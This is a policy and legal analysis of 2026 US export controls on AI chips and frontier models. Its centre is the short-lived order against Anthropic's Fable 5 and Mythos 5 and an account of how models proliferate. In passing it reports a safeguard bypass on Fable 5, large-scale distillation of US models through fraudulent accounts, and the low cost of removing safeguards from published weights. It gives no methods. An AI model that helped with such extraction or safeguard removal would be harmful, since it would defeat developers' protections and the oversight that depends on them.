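The rule also applies beyond the direct customer. For example, it covers a data centre that serves an Indian company if that company trains models for a Chinese company, takes part in training them or is "providing" models to it. "Providing" could cover many activities. If it includes selling chatbot subscriptions, the rule restricts some rented models through the chips they run on. WilmerHale notes that there is no exception for American companies' foreign data centres, so the same would apply to an American developer that serves Chinese customers from Malaysia. The rule does not cover chips inside the United States, because they have not been exported.

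#### Presumed knowledge

Section 744.24 makes it much harder for a chip seller to argue that it did not know about a data centre's Chinese tenant when it asked sensible questions but received vague answers. The seller must obtain information about how the data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone in Macau or a D:5 country owns or controls them. If the data centre will not or cannot provide enough information, the seller is presumed to have "knowledge" of the forbidden use unless it resolves the doubt before going ahead.

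The presumption turns a rule about what a company knows into something close to a duty to investigate. It will cover some innocent sales. A data centre in Singapore may have no Chinese customers and still refuse to disclose its contracts because it promised its customers confidentiality. The seller then has to get the information another way, apply for a licence or give up the sale. But without the presumption, a data centre that did serve Chinese companies would have a strong reason to hide this from its suppliers.

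The duties continue after delivery. For shipments that need no licence, the seller must tell the recipient that a later change to the forbidden use will require one. If the data centre makes that change, BIS treats it as an in-country transfer, even though the chips stay in the same racks and the company holding them took no part in the original sale.

#### The exception for recommender systems

Companies can provide computing power without this licence if the customer uses it only for a "commercial recommender system", such as software that ranks products in an online shop or videos on a social network. They must report the arrangement to BIS. The system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for ranking, filtering or suggesting, and it may not generate new text, images, software or other content. A retailer would lose the exception if it added a chatbot to its recommendation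 system or also used the same chips to train a language model.

The rule's text and its explanatory preamble differ on this exception. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the preamble says data centres serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days and then need a licence, but the regulation itself exempts them. A court would normally follow the regulation, but Katten sensibly advises companies to confirm that the exception is available before relying on it.

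### Whether the statute allows the rule

BIS calls section 744.24 a logical extension of existing controls. The agency's best legal argument is that a change of end use or end user abroad is an in-country transfer under ECRA. Suppose a Malaysian data centre rents 1,000 H100s to local banks, then rents them to a Chinese AI company instead. The user of the chips has changed in an ordinary sense, so BIS does not have to argue that "export" includes rental.

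The argument is weaker for a data centre that already had the Chinese customer on 19 November 2026 and continues to serve it, because nothing about the use changes. Under the rule, such data centres must still obtain a licence within 90 days (by 17 February 2027, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer calculate) or "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale note that BIS has not identified the prohibition that these licences would lift. The threat may work anyway, because a data centre that needs new American chips every year has a strong reason to comply, whether or not it has broken any law.

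BIS's earlier advice on cloud computing and its support for the Remote Access Security Act also count against a broad reading of its powers. A court could weigh them as the Supreme Court weighed past presidents' practice in the tariff case. But Congress wrote "end-use" into ECRA itself, and restricting the use of American chips is much closer to that statute's purpose than taxing imports was to the purpose of the emergency powers act.

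A court may not decide this for some time. ECRA exempts BIS's decisions from most of the ordinary law on judicial review of agencies, so a company would probably have to argue that BIS had exceeded its powers altogether, or raise the point in its defence after BIS had penalised it.

An older rule, section 744.23, requires a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. According to Holland & Knight, BIS now says that these words have always covered a company that remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing power, and advises anyone who broke the rule on that reading to report themselves. The two sections can lead to opposite results, as these examples with H100s show.

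| Chinese company's share of the data centre | Over the limit in 744.24? | Main user under 744.23? |
|---|---|---|
| 300 chips of 400 | No | Yes |
| 5,000 chips of 100,000 | Yes | No |
| 700 chips of 2,000 | No | No |

Morrison Foerster describe BIS's assertions about earlier deployments as contestable, and the May 2025 statement gives companies a good argument against them. In it, BIS said that a licence might be needed for chips that cloud providers would use to train models for Chinese companies, if the models were for weapons or military intelligence. A reader would hardly have guessed that a licence was already required whenever a Chinese company was the main user. BIS could answer that the statement concerned other sections and was not meant as a full list of controls. That may be a correct reading of the wording, but it is a weak basis for penalising a company that relied on the statement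 in its planning.

### What a catch-all still needs

However open-ended its wording, a catch-all export control applies only if the item is within the country's jurisdiction, the law regulates the act, and someone knows enough to trigger the control. The following cases concern an American developer's unlisted model and a foreign laboratory that designs long-range missiles in a country covered by section 744.3.

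| Case | Item within US jurisdiction? | Regulated act? | Does anyone know? | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer emails the weights to the laboratory, knowing its work | Yes | Export | Yes | Yes |
| The developer emails them to a trading company, with no sign that it is buying for the laboratory | Yes | Export | No | No, unless BIS sends a notice |
| The developer sells the laboratory online access, knowing its work | Yes | Support by a US person | Yes | Yes |
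| The laboratory downloads weights that the developer has published | No | None by the developer at that point | No | No |
| A foreign developer sends the laboratory a model made without American people or technology | No | None under US law | Perhaps | No |

Adding more general words to the list of items would not change any of the three negative answers. In the case of the trading company, the item is already covered, but the developer does not know who the real buyer is. A notice from BIS can solve this only if an official identifies the buyer before the developer sends the file. With a shipment of machine tools, the government may have weeks to find out, and it can stop the goods in transit. A transfer of weights may take only a few hours, and the laboratory can keep a copy even if BIS notifies the developer the next morning.

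## The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government has used a catch-all power on AI models themselves only once, in June 2026, against two Anthropic products built on the same underlying model. Anthropic offered Claude Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards, to the public. It provided Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

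### Eighteen days

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. At 5:21 p.m. that Friday, it received an "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He ordered the company not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to the Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. It still allowed Americans to use the models, but Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it disabled both for everyone.

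Officials and the company's technical staff then met almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for the organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) puts the number of organisations at more than 100, including major companies and government agencies. Lutnick did not mention Fable 5. For four days, the government allowed foreign staff at those organisations to use Mythos 5, the less guarded version, but not Fable 5. This made some sense because officials could vet the named organisations but not the general public.

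On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he referred to the Bureau of Industry and Security's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July. By then Anthropic had added a new filter and promised the government, among other things, earlier access to its strongest models, quick warnings about weaknesses in their safeguards, and computing power for government research.

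### How serious the problem was

The government acted after learning that researchers had reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents the government's position as described by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, who said that the bypass made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. A senior White House official quoted in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* (Bracy) said export controls were "a last resort" after hours of pleading with the company.

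Anthropic considered the finding minor. It reported that several weaker models, including some from competitors, could find the same software flaws, and that the bypass had not unlocked any ability unique to Mythos. About 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported the company in an open letter, arguing that the order had taken good tools away from defenders.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defended the decision before a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he said the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and that he referred to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body. But according to Anthropic, researchers from that centre had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic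 had an interest in making the problem look small. Still, it named the models that could do the same work, a claim outsiders could check, while the government offered no comparable public evidence.

Officials may also have been concerned about Chinese access. Semafor reported that the United States worried about Anthropic giving Mythos to a partner too closely linked to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, cautions that a similar account came from a single source and that Anthropic said the government had never raised the issue with it. The motive matters legally because the powers Lutnick used fit a worry about Chinese access better than a general worry about safeguards.

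Hoefer also separates two tests that a government could apply to a model. The first is whether the model lets an adversary do something that other tools don't already allow. The second is whether the model has a dangerous ability, even if other tools have it too. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models matters only under the first test, where it is a good defence. The case for the second test is that a government cannot take back an ability once it has spread. This is a strong reason to act early when a company is about to send weights abroad. It is a weaker reason when customers rent access to the model, because the developer can close their accounts, although it cannot recall answers the model has already given.

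### The two legal grounds

According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick cited section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), which concerns emerging and foundational technologies, and section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), a catch-all for military intelligence.

Section 4817 allows the Commerce Secretary to control a new technology by letter, but only after several departments have identified the technology as essential to national security. In the text published by FindLaw, Congress tells the Secretary to control "technology identified pursuant to subsection (a)" and allows interim controls, such as informing a person that an export needs a licence. Subsection (a) sets out the identification process, which must include a period for public comment.

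Kessler told the House committee that the Anthropic order had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one, because BIS doesn't necessarily consult other departments on "is informed" letters as it does on licence applications. That may be enough under section 744.22(b), which requires no such process, but it does not explain how the two models met the condition in section 4817. The government could argue that an interim control is of little use if officials must first wait for public comments. This is a sensible policy argument, but a court would have to read "identified pursuant to subsection (a)" very loosely to accept it.

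Section 4817 has another limit. The Secretary may not use it to control technology described in the part of the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) that contains the Berman Amendment, which protects "informational materials" from IEEPA controls. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, treats the amendment as a limit that the EAR lack. But if a court accepted that a model or its answers are informational materials, the government could not rely on section 4817 to control them, whatever the regulations allowed.

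Section 744.22(b) gave Lutnick a firmer basis, at least for some transfers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* lets the agency require a licence for "specific exports, reexports, or transfers (in-country) of any item subject to the EAR", but only if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will serve or be diverted to military intelligence in Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Syria or Venezuela.

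BIS used both open and closed lists in this section. Within the ten countries, military-intelligence users "include, but are not limited to" the organisations the section names, such as Russia's GRU. For users located anywhere else, the list is exhaustive. BIS had therefore already considered how far the section should extend outside those countries, and chose to limit it to named organisations.

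### Is the model "technology"?

Under ECRA, technology is information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item. Lutnick's letter did not identify any item that the two models were necessary to develop, produce or use. Mayer Brown points out that BIS had controlled model weights before, in the January 2025 framework, but never a model as such.

This gap affects the two grounds differently. Section 744.22(b) applies to any item, so the government could control a copy sent abroad without treating the models as technology. Section 4817 covers only technology, so the government had to treat them as technology to rely on it. The deemed export rules cover only technology and source code, so most of the order's effect on foreigners inside the United States also depended on the models being one or the other.

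Rozenshtein, a law professor, thought the government's authority was plausible, and tested it on three things the order might control:

- **The weights** fit best, because they are the thing that a recipient would need to run the model. But they never leave the servers when customers use the model online, so a control on weights would mainly affect foreign employees. It could shut out some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards.
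- **Particular answers** could also be technology, for instance if they contained information necessary to develop or use controlled software for cyberattacks.
- **Access to the model** was much harder to bring within the rules. The government would have to justify a ban on all foreign access as a precaution, on the ground that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous answers.

On the last argument, the order's legality depends partly on how well the filters worked, which the two sides disputed. If they worked, most of the banned answers were harmless text that no export rule covers, but if they failed badly, cutting off everyone might have been the only way to prevent unlicensed exports.

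### Is access a "release"?

Rozenshtein wrote on 15 June, a day before Bloomberg published the letter. The later Harvard Law Review essay could respond to the letter's wording. Lutnick had placed a licence requirement on the two models, without mentioning particular answers or the controlled items those answers might help to make. The essay adds that an answer does not exist until someone asks for it, and that BIS explained in 2016 that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release.

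Sending text to a customer does not release the model's technology, according to the essay. BIS's earlier advice on cloud software and the House's vote for the Remote Access Security Act both support this interpretation.

The government would likely reply by pointing to distillation. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese laboratories distill its models. The essay compares distillation with reverse engineering. Someone with enough patience can recover source code from object code, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports.

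The comparison is useful but does not settle the point, because BIS's express exclusion of object code shows what the agency chose to exempt, not necessarily what "release" means. A better answer is that distillation produces a different model with some of the same abilities, without revealing the original's weights. The essay's further suggestion that Fable might escape the regulations as widely disseminated software is weak, since the public could use Fable but not download it.

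Lutnick's letter, as quoted in the essay, covered "sending or taking" the model out of the country and "release of the model" to foreign nationals. Anthropic could have argued that serving customers online was neither, and continued to do so. But Mayer Brown read the letter as treating online access as a release, and a mistake could have led to prosecution. According to a customer's complaint described in TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. With so little time and such severe penalties, a company will usually follow the broadest reading of an unclear order, even if a court might later prefer a narrow one.

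### From ten countries to the whole world

Freifeld reported for Reuters that Lutnick's letter cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. The government could defend a worldwide requirement by pointing to the risk of diversion. Section 744.22 covers the ten countries' military intelligence users wherever they are, and a company that cannot check its customers' nationality is unlikely to recognise a Russian intelligence officer who opens an account in Canada.

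Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave a factual basis for fears about foreign intelligence services. But the firm knows of no precedent for using these provisions to require a licence for every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose. The word "specific" in section 744.22(b) is also a problem, because it is hard to describe all transfers to all foreigners as "specific exports". The 2022 letter to Nvidia, by contrast, named two chips and two destinations.

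The diversion argument is strongest for model weights, because a company in Toronto could send a copy to Moscow in an afternoon, possibly without anyone noticing. A customer with only online access can share an account or pass on answers, but cannot pass on the model. Lutnick was therefore relying on a risk that applied mostly to weights, which Anthropic was not offering its customers.

The section's licensing policy is also a poor fit for a worldwide ban. BIS reviews applications under it with a presumption of denial, which makes sense for the GRU but, as worded, would also have applied to a British hospital. Section 4817 is more flexible but also weighs against a worldwide ban, because Congress requires the Secretary to consider the lists of restricted countries and the technology's likely uses and users when setting the level of control.

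The examples below show how much the legal case varied among people who lost access on the same evening.

| Who lost access | What the person received | Best argument for the cut-off | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A British engineer at Anthropic who worked on the weights | The weights | Deemed export of technology | Britain is not one of the ten countries |
| A customer in Toronto | Answers | Some answers might be technology | The model stayed on its servers |
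| A French student in Boston | Answers | Access is a "release" | The answers do not reveal the model |
| A Russian military intelligence officer | Answers | Support by a US person, with or without a letter | Anthropic had to know who the customer was |
| An American in Ohio | Answers | None, as the order did not cover Americans | Anthropic could not separate Americans from foreigners |

Other powers would not have fully solved the problem. Entry 4E091 did not cover remote access. Sanctions under IEEPA can reach services, and the Treasury has already restricted some cloud services for Russia. But according to the Harvard Law Review essay, the Berman Amendment applies directly to IEEPA sanctions, and the Treasury has no close equivalent of an "is informed" letter.

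Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could take a more orderly approach by using 0Y521, a holding category on its control list for items it has not yet classified permanently. Once officials knew which technical features worried them, they could publish an entry describing those features, and every developer could compare its models with the description. This would be a closed list that BIS can extend quickly, but it would not settle whether online access is an export.

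Four members of the House, two from each party, raised many of these points with Lutnick on 18 June. They asked twelve questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter from Rep. Liccardo's office, and requested answers by 26 June. Their questions included whether the department had followed the process for identifying emerging technologies, what facts supported a risk of military-intelligence use, whether other public models had the same ability, and whether officials had tested those models by the same standard. They also asked what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted and who would decide, which a company would normally know if it had received a licensing decision under a published rule.

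### Why no court ruled

Anthropic negotiated, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued. The San Jose company makes software for lawyers, and some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside, calling the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

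According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026), Legion argued that the order went beyond ECRA, IEEPA and the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions. It also argued that Fable and its answers were informational materials, and that no classification on the control list covered access to a model in the cloud. The last point was true but could not have won the case alone, because catch-all controls exist to cover unlisted items. Legion needed to show that access was not an export.

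The government withdrew the order a week after Legion filed. Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July that the company had voluntarily dropped its claims. A judge would probably have dismissed the case anyway, because there was no order left to set aside. The government therefore did not have to abandon its reading of the law when it ended the controls.

If the order had lasted, Legion would also have had to overcome ECRA's exemption from ordinary judicial review. Section 4821, in the text on GovInfo, extends that exemption to the Administrative Procedure Act's rules on public comment. The comment period for emerging technologies still applies because Congress required it separately in section 4817.

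Critics have objected to this kind of exemption for decades. In 1991 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies agency procedure, recommended repealing the same exemption in an earlier export statute. It thought courts could generally review Commerce Department decisions under ordinary standards, as long as Congress limited the burden on foreign policy and national security.

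Even without the exemption, a company in Anthropic's position has good reasons to settle, because it loses customers every day its product is unavailable and officials can restore the product much faster than a court can. HSF Kramer suggests that other companies may also get better results from cooperating. If so, courts will seldom have the chance to define the limits of such letters.

### Speed, breadth and the missing reasons

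The letter ended all access to both models outside Anthropic within hours, and customers held no copies that had to be recovered. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* sets out the legal defence of acting this way, which is that officials who believe dangerous abilities are reaching foreigners can stop the transfer first and settle the technical dispute afterwards. A legislature that wants this option has to give someone the power to act before all the facts are known.

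The defence is more convincing for the first few days of the worldwide ban than for the full two and a half weeks. Officials could have narrowed the order after speaking to Anthropic's engineers, for example by exempting close allies or the company's own staff. They did exempt the staff, but only for Mythos 5 and only after two weeks.

The users who lost access included the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that was testing the models. Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, complained that a foreign government had switched off a system that British hospitals were piloting. In France, Bruno Retailleau, a presidential candidate and former interior minister, said the episode was a wake-up call about depending on other countries' technology. The European Commission warned that the controls "should not be discriminatory", according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce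 Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*. The order, which was meant to protect American security, also gave allied governments a reason to buy fewer American models.

Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect information about users' citizenship and nationality. HSF Kramer presumes that it did so to comply with the order. With these records, the company could obey a future order without disconnecting Americans, but it would have to ask ordinary subscribers for information that an online service would not otherwise need.

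The public learned of the order from Anthropic. The Cato Institute criticised this as incompatible with the rule of law when officials deny millions of people a technology. Some secrecy is easy to defend, since explaining in detail how to get round a model's safeguards would help attackers, but the government could have published its legal reasoning and its standard for judging models without describing the method. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls" Directive* proposed public guidance on the nature of the threat, the steps needed to remove it and how likely similar restrictions on other models are.

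Competitors had to guess instead. On the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners, though no published order required it to. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* describes the action against Anthropic as the mandatory clearance regime that the president's 2 June executive order had disclaimed. Kessler came close to confirming this in July when asked how the government could make the next laboratory cooperate with a voluntary review, replying that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

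## How frontier models spread, and which rules reach each route

Proliferation is the spread of a frontier model, or of the means to build an equal one, to new holders. A new holder may have a copy of the weights or a separately trained model that performs about as well. A copy has all of the original's abilities immediately, while a separately trained model takes months and a large budget to build and may match the original in mathematics but not in hacking. Export law developed around things that move, so it is better suited to controlling copies than to cases where, for example, a company in Beijing trains a model as good as one from San Francisco and no file crosses a border.

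A customer who only rents access is not a new holder, because the developer can close the account.

### How long a lead lasts

Keeping a model's weights within its borders gives a country an advantage only until someone elsewhere has an equally capable model. Testers estimate how long that takes by finding the older American or closed model that performs about as well as the best trailing model.

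The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's testing body, treats models as students and test tasks as exam questions. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI (2026) fitted this formula to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks, covering cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Every 400 points on its published scale multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. This 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times those of DeepSeek's model. If DeepSeek's model solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93 per cent of the time.

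CAISI concluded that V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released roughly eight months earlier. In DeepSeek's own tests, V4 Pro matched American models that were only two months old. Much of the difference comes from the choice of tests. V4 Pro nearly equalled GPT-5.5 on mathematics competitions, but on PortBench, a programming test that CAISI does not publish, it scored 44 per cent while GPT-5.5 scored 78. Havard Tveit Ihle, a Norwegian researcher quoted in Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*, found a similar pattern, with Chinese models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones.

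CAISI's estimate of an eight-month gap is probably a better measure of general ability than DeepSeek's estimate of two months, because CAISI committed to its tests before it saw the results, and a developer can't easily train for questions it has never seen. Whether the gap is widening remains in dispute. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and cites an independent index on which the gap has stayed fairly constant.

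Later estimates vary with the model and the skill tested. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, released in June. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one index and uses it to compare each country's best models. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, compares open and closed models on cyber tasks, and Clark's *Import AI 465* (2026) quotes its figures. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* does the same for GLM-5.3, the successor that Z.ai announced in August.

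| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models, overall | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and US models, overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and US models, cyber | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | Best Chinese and best US models | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| Epoch AI, from January 2026 | Best open and best closed models | 4 months on average |
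| AISI, 2026 | Open and closed models, cyber | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in most of 2025 |
| Barry, 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models, cyber | 6 to 7 months |

An overall score can hide a serious weakness. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 came within a few months of the leading models on some tests. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it never achieved the most severe kind of break-in on 41 exploit tasks, while the strongest models did so on 20 of them on average.

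None of these measurements distinguishes between the routes the followers took to catch up. A developer may have matched a six-month-old American model through its own research, through answers collected from American models, or through both.

### Publication

Publishing a model's weights spreads copies faster than any other route, because the developer distributes them to everyone at once. Z.ai chose to delay releasing the weights of GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that on 14 August 2026 the company warned that the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks of safety work. It then released all 320 billion weights under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

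Epoch AI later ran a controlled test on the Firefox browser, summarised in *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each, by studying security patches that had not yet reached users.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, estimates that removing the model's safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in computing. It also says that published models are hard to trace because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product without disclosing where it came from. The committees had documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool, so their evidence is stronger on commercial use than on crime. On crime, they cite public reports that an attacker who breached several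 South Korean banks in the autumn used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model.

### Theft

There is little public evidence of theft, partly because a thief leaves the original in place and the owner may not notice. In the best-known case, a 2023 leak, someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model on a public forum about a week after Meta gave them to approved researchers. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets, but the stolen documents described chips and data centres and included no finished model.

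In testimony to the House select committee on China, Mahmood lists espionage and theft among the methods the US government should expect, and argues that in their most extreme form they would involve substantial support from China's security services. This is a judgement about motive and means, and nobody has published a rate of theft to compare with the lag figures.

### Distillation

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, doesn't require access to the other model's weights. Mahmood describes a February 2026 memo in which OpenAI accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of using "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" to extract its models' abilities. Anthropic reported the same month that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages roughly 700 exchanges per account, which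 a legitimate heavy user could also reach.

In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA jointly warned that companies had extracted billions of tokens from US AI models since 2024. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) lists the accused companies as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to MeriTalk, the targets included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

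Billions of tokens is a small amount beside the trillions that a developer uses in pre-training. Ten billion tokens would be a thousandth of a ten-trillion-token training set, and training a model with 30 billion active weights on them takes only

6 × (3 × 10^10) × 10^10 = 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP.

The companies would therefore have used the answers mainly in later training, where a few good worked examples can teach a skill that raw web pages do not. The reported volumes show extensive copying, but not how much of any model's ability came from it. Kimi K3's weakness at hacking suggests a limit to what copying can transfer. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises distillation as a possible explanation for that weakness. This is plausible because a company that learns from a guarded model sees only the answers that the safeguards let through.

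### Rented computing abroad

A developer that cannot buy advanced chips can still train a model on chips that someone else owns. This produces a new model rather than a copy of an existing one. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power shipped since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. These figures are based on where the chips arrived, so they understate the computing power that Chinese developers can use. Chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia, for example, are counted as Malaysian.

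Smuggling is the illegal alternative. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a US Justice Department case against a network that moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At $30,000 a chip, that is about 5,300 chips. If they all performed like H100s at 40 per cent of peak speed, they would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 55 days and California's 10^26 in about 18 months.

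By late November 2026, these sources of computing power were under pressure. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls, the state of China's own chips and the crackdown on distillation.

### People and methods

Researchers carry methods with them when they change jobs. Moonshot AI's chief executive and Tencent's chief AI scientist both returned to China from the United States. But Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, warns against generalising from prominent returnees. Of 100 AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at US institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth as much as US ones, and researchers there have less freedom to experiment because chips are scarce.

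Methods can also spread through papers, conversations and published code. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) cites a study of the methods behind the large models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. It found that about half of these innovations took fewer than eight H100 chips, or around 10^21 FLOP, to develop. At the speed assumed earlier, eight chips perform that many operations in under four days. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size. But some of the most valuable methods can be shown to work only at large scale, so a small group may be unable to tell whether a promising idea works in a frontier model.

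### Independent development

Epoch AI's estimates of training compute show that a follower may need far less than a leader. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4 and Alibaba released the open-weight Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking. They scored 147 and 145 on Epoch's index, close enough for their margins of error to overlap. Epoch estimates that Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, though it calls this figure speculative, and that Alibaba's model took 4.8 × 10^24, about a hundredth as much. By that estimate, Alibaba's model would have fallen below both the EU and California thresholds even if the company had trained it in California.

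A developer may be able to improve a model without a new pre-training run. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai's statement that the model used the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from later training.

Few countries can develop frontier models independently. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of a leading model grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year, and note that two countries control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier systems. For now, China is therefore the only rival of the United States in a position to develop such models independently.

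### Which rules reach each route

The table shows how three kinds of rule apply to the routes. The closed list is the imaginary American statute that requires a licence only "to train or export" a covered model. The catch-all is Part 744 of the EAR, including the data-centre rule of November 2026. The fourth column gives the most any American law could plausibly do.

| Route | Closed list | Catch-all | What a national rule could do | Main gap |
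|---|---|---|---|---|
| American developer publishes weights | Probably | No, because published information is outside the EAR | Require a licence before release, within free-speech limits | Wording |
| Foreign developer publishes weights | No | No | Restrict use at home | Jurisdiction |
| Theft | Yes, on paper | Yes, on paper | Require security measures and punish thieves who are caught | Detection |
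| Distillation | No | Only where the developer knows of a forbidden use | Make developers check their customers | Wording and detection |
| Rented computing abroad | No | Partly | Control chips made with American technology | Detection |
| People and unpublished methods | No | Only for known support of weapons or certain military and intelligence users | Restrict some jobs and disclosures | Detection |
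| Independent development abroad | No | No | Control inputs such as chips | Jurisdiction |

A gap of wording exists where a government has authority over the people involved and could find out what they did, but the rule does not cover their conduct. Amending the rule can close the gap. The clearest example is publication by an American company. Congress or BIS could end the exemption for published weights with one sentence, and the company would know that the change applied to it.

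Such a sentence can be hard to write for distillation. Toner (2026) told a Senate hearing that major AI companies routinely distil their own largest models into cheaper ones, as Google does for Gemini Flash, and that academics distil commercial models for research. A ban on "training a model on the outputs of a covered model" would cover all of this. Adding "without the developer's permission" would exempt these uses, but what was illegal would then depend on private terms of service, which a developer could change at any time. Under the one-tenth test that entry 4E091 relied on for generated data, ten billion tokens in a ten-trillion-token run would have been far too few to count.

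Just Security suggests avoiding the definition problem by using existing legal powers, in stages, against the companies responsible. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubts that the government's plan will worry Chinese laboratories much. Z.ai's experience supports that doubt, since it released GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 when it was already on the Entity List, which restricts exports *to* it.

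A jurisdictional gap is different because a rule may cover the conduct fully and still have no force where it happens. American courts presume that a federal statute applies only within the United States unless Congress indicates otherwise. Even when Congress does so clearly, American officials have no way to stop a company in Beijing from uploading a model. Congress could ban American firms from using the model, but a firm in Jakarta could still download it. The Chinese government has more direct power over the upload, and the House committees note reports that it has considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

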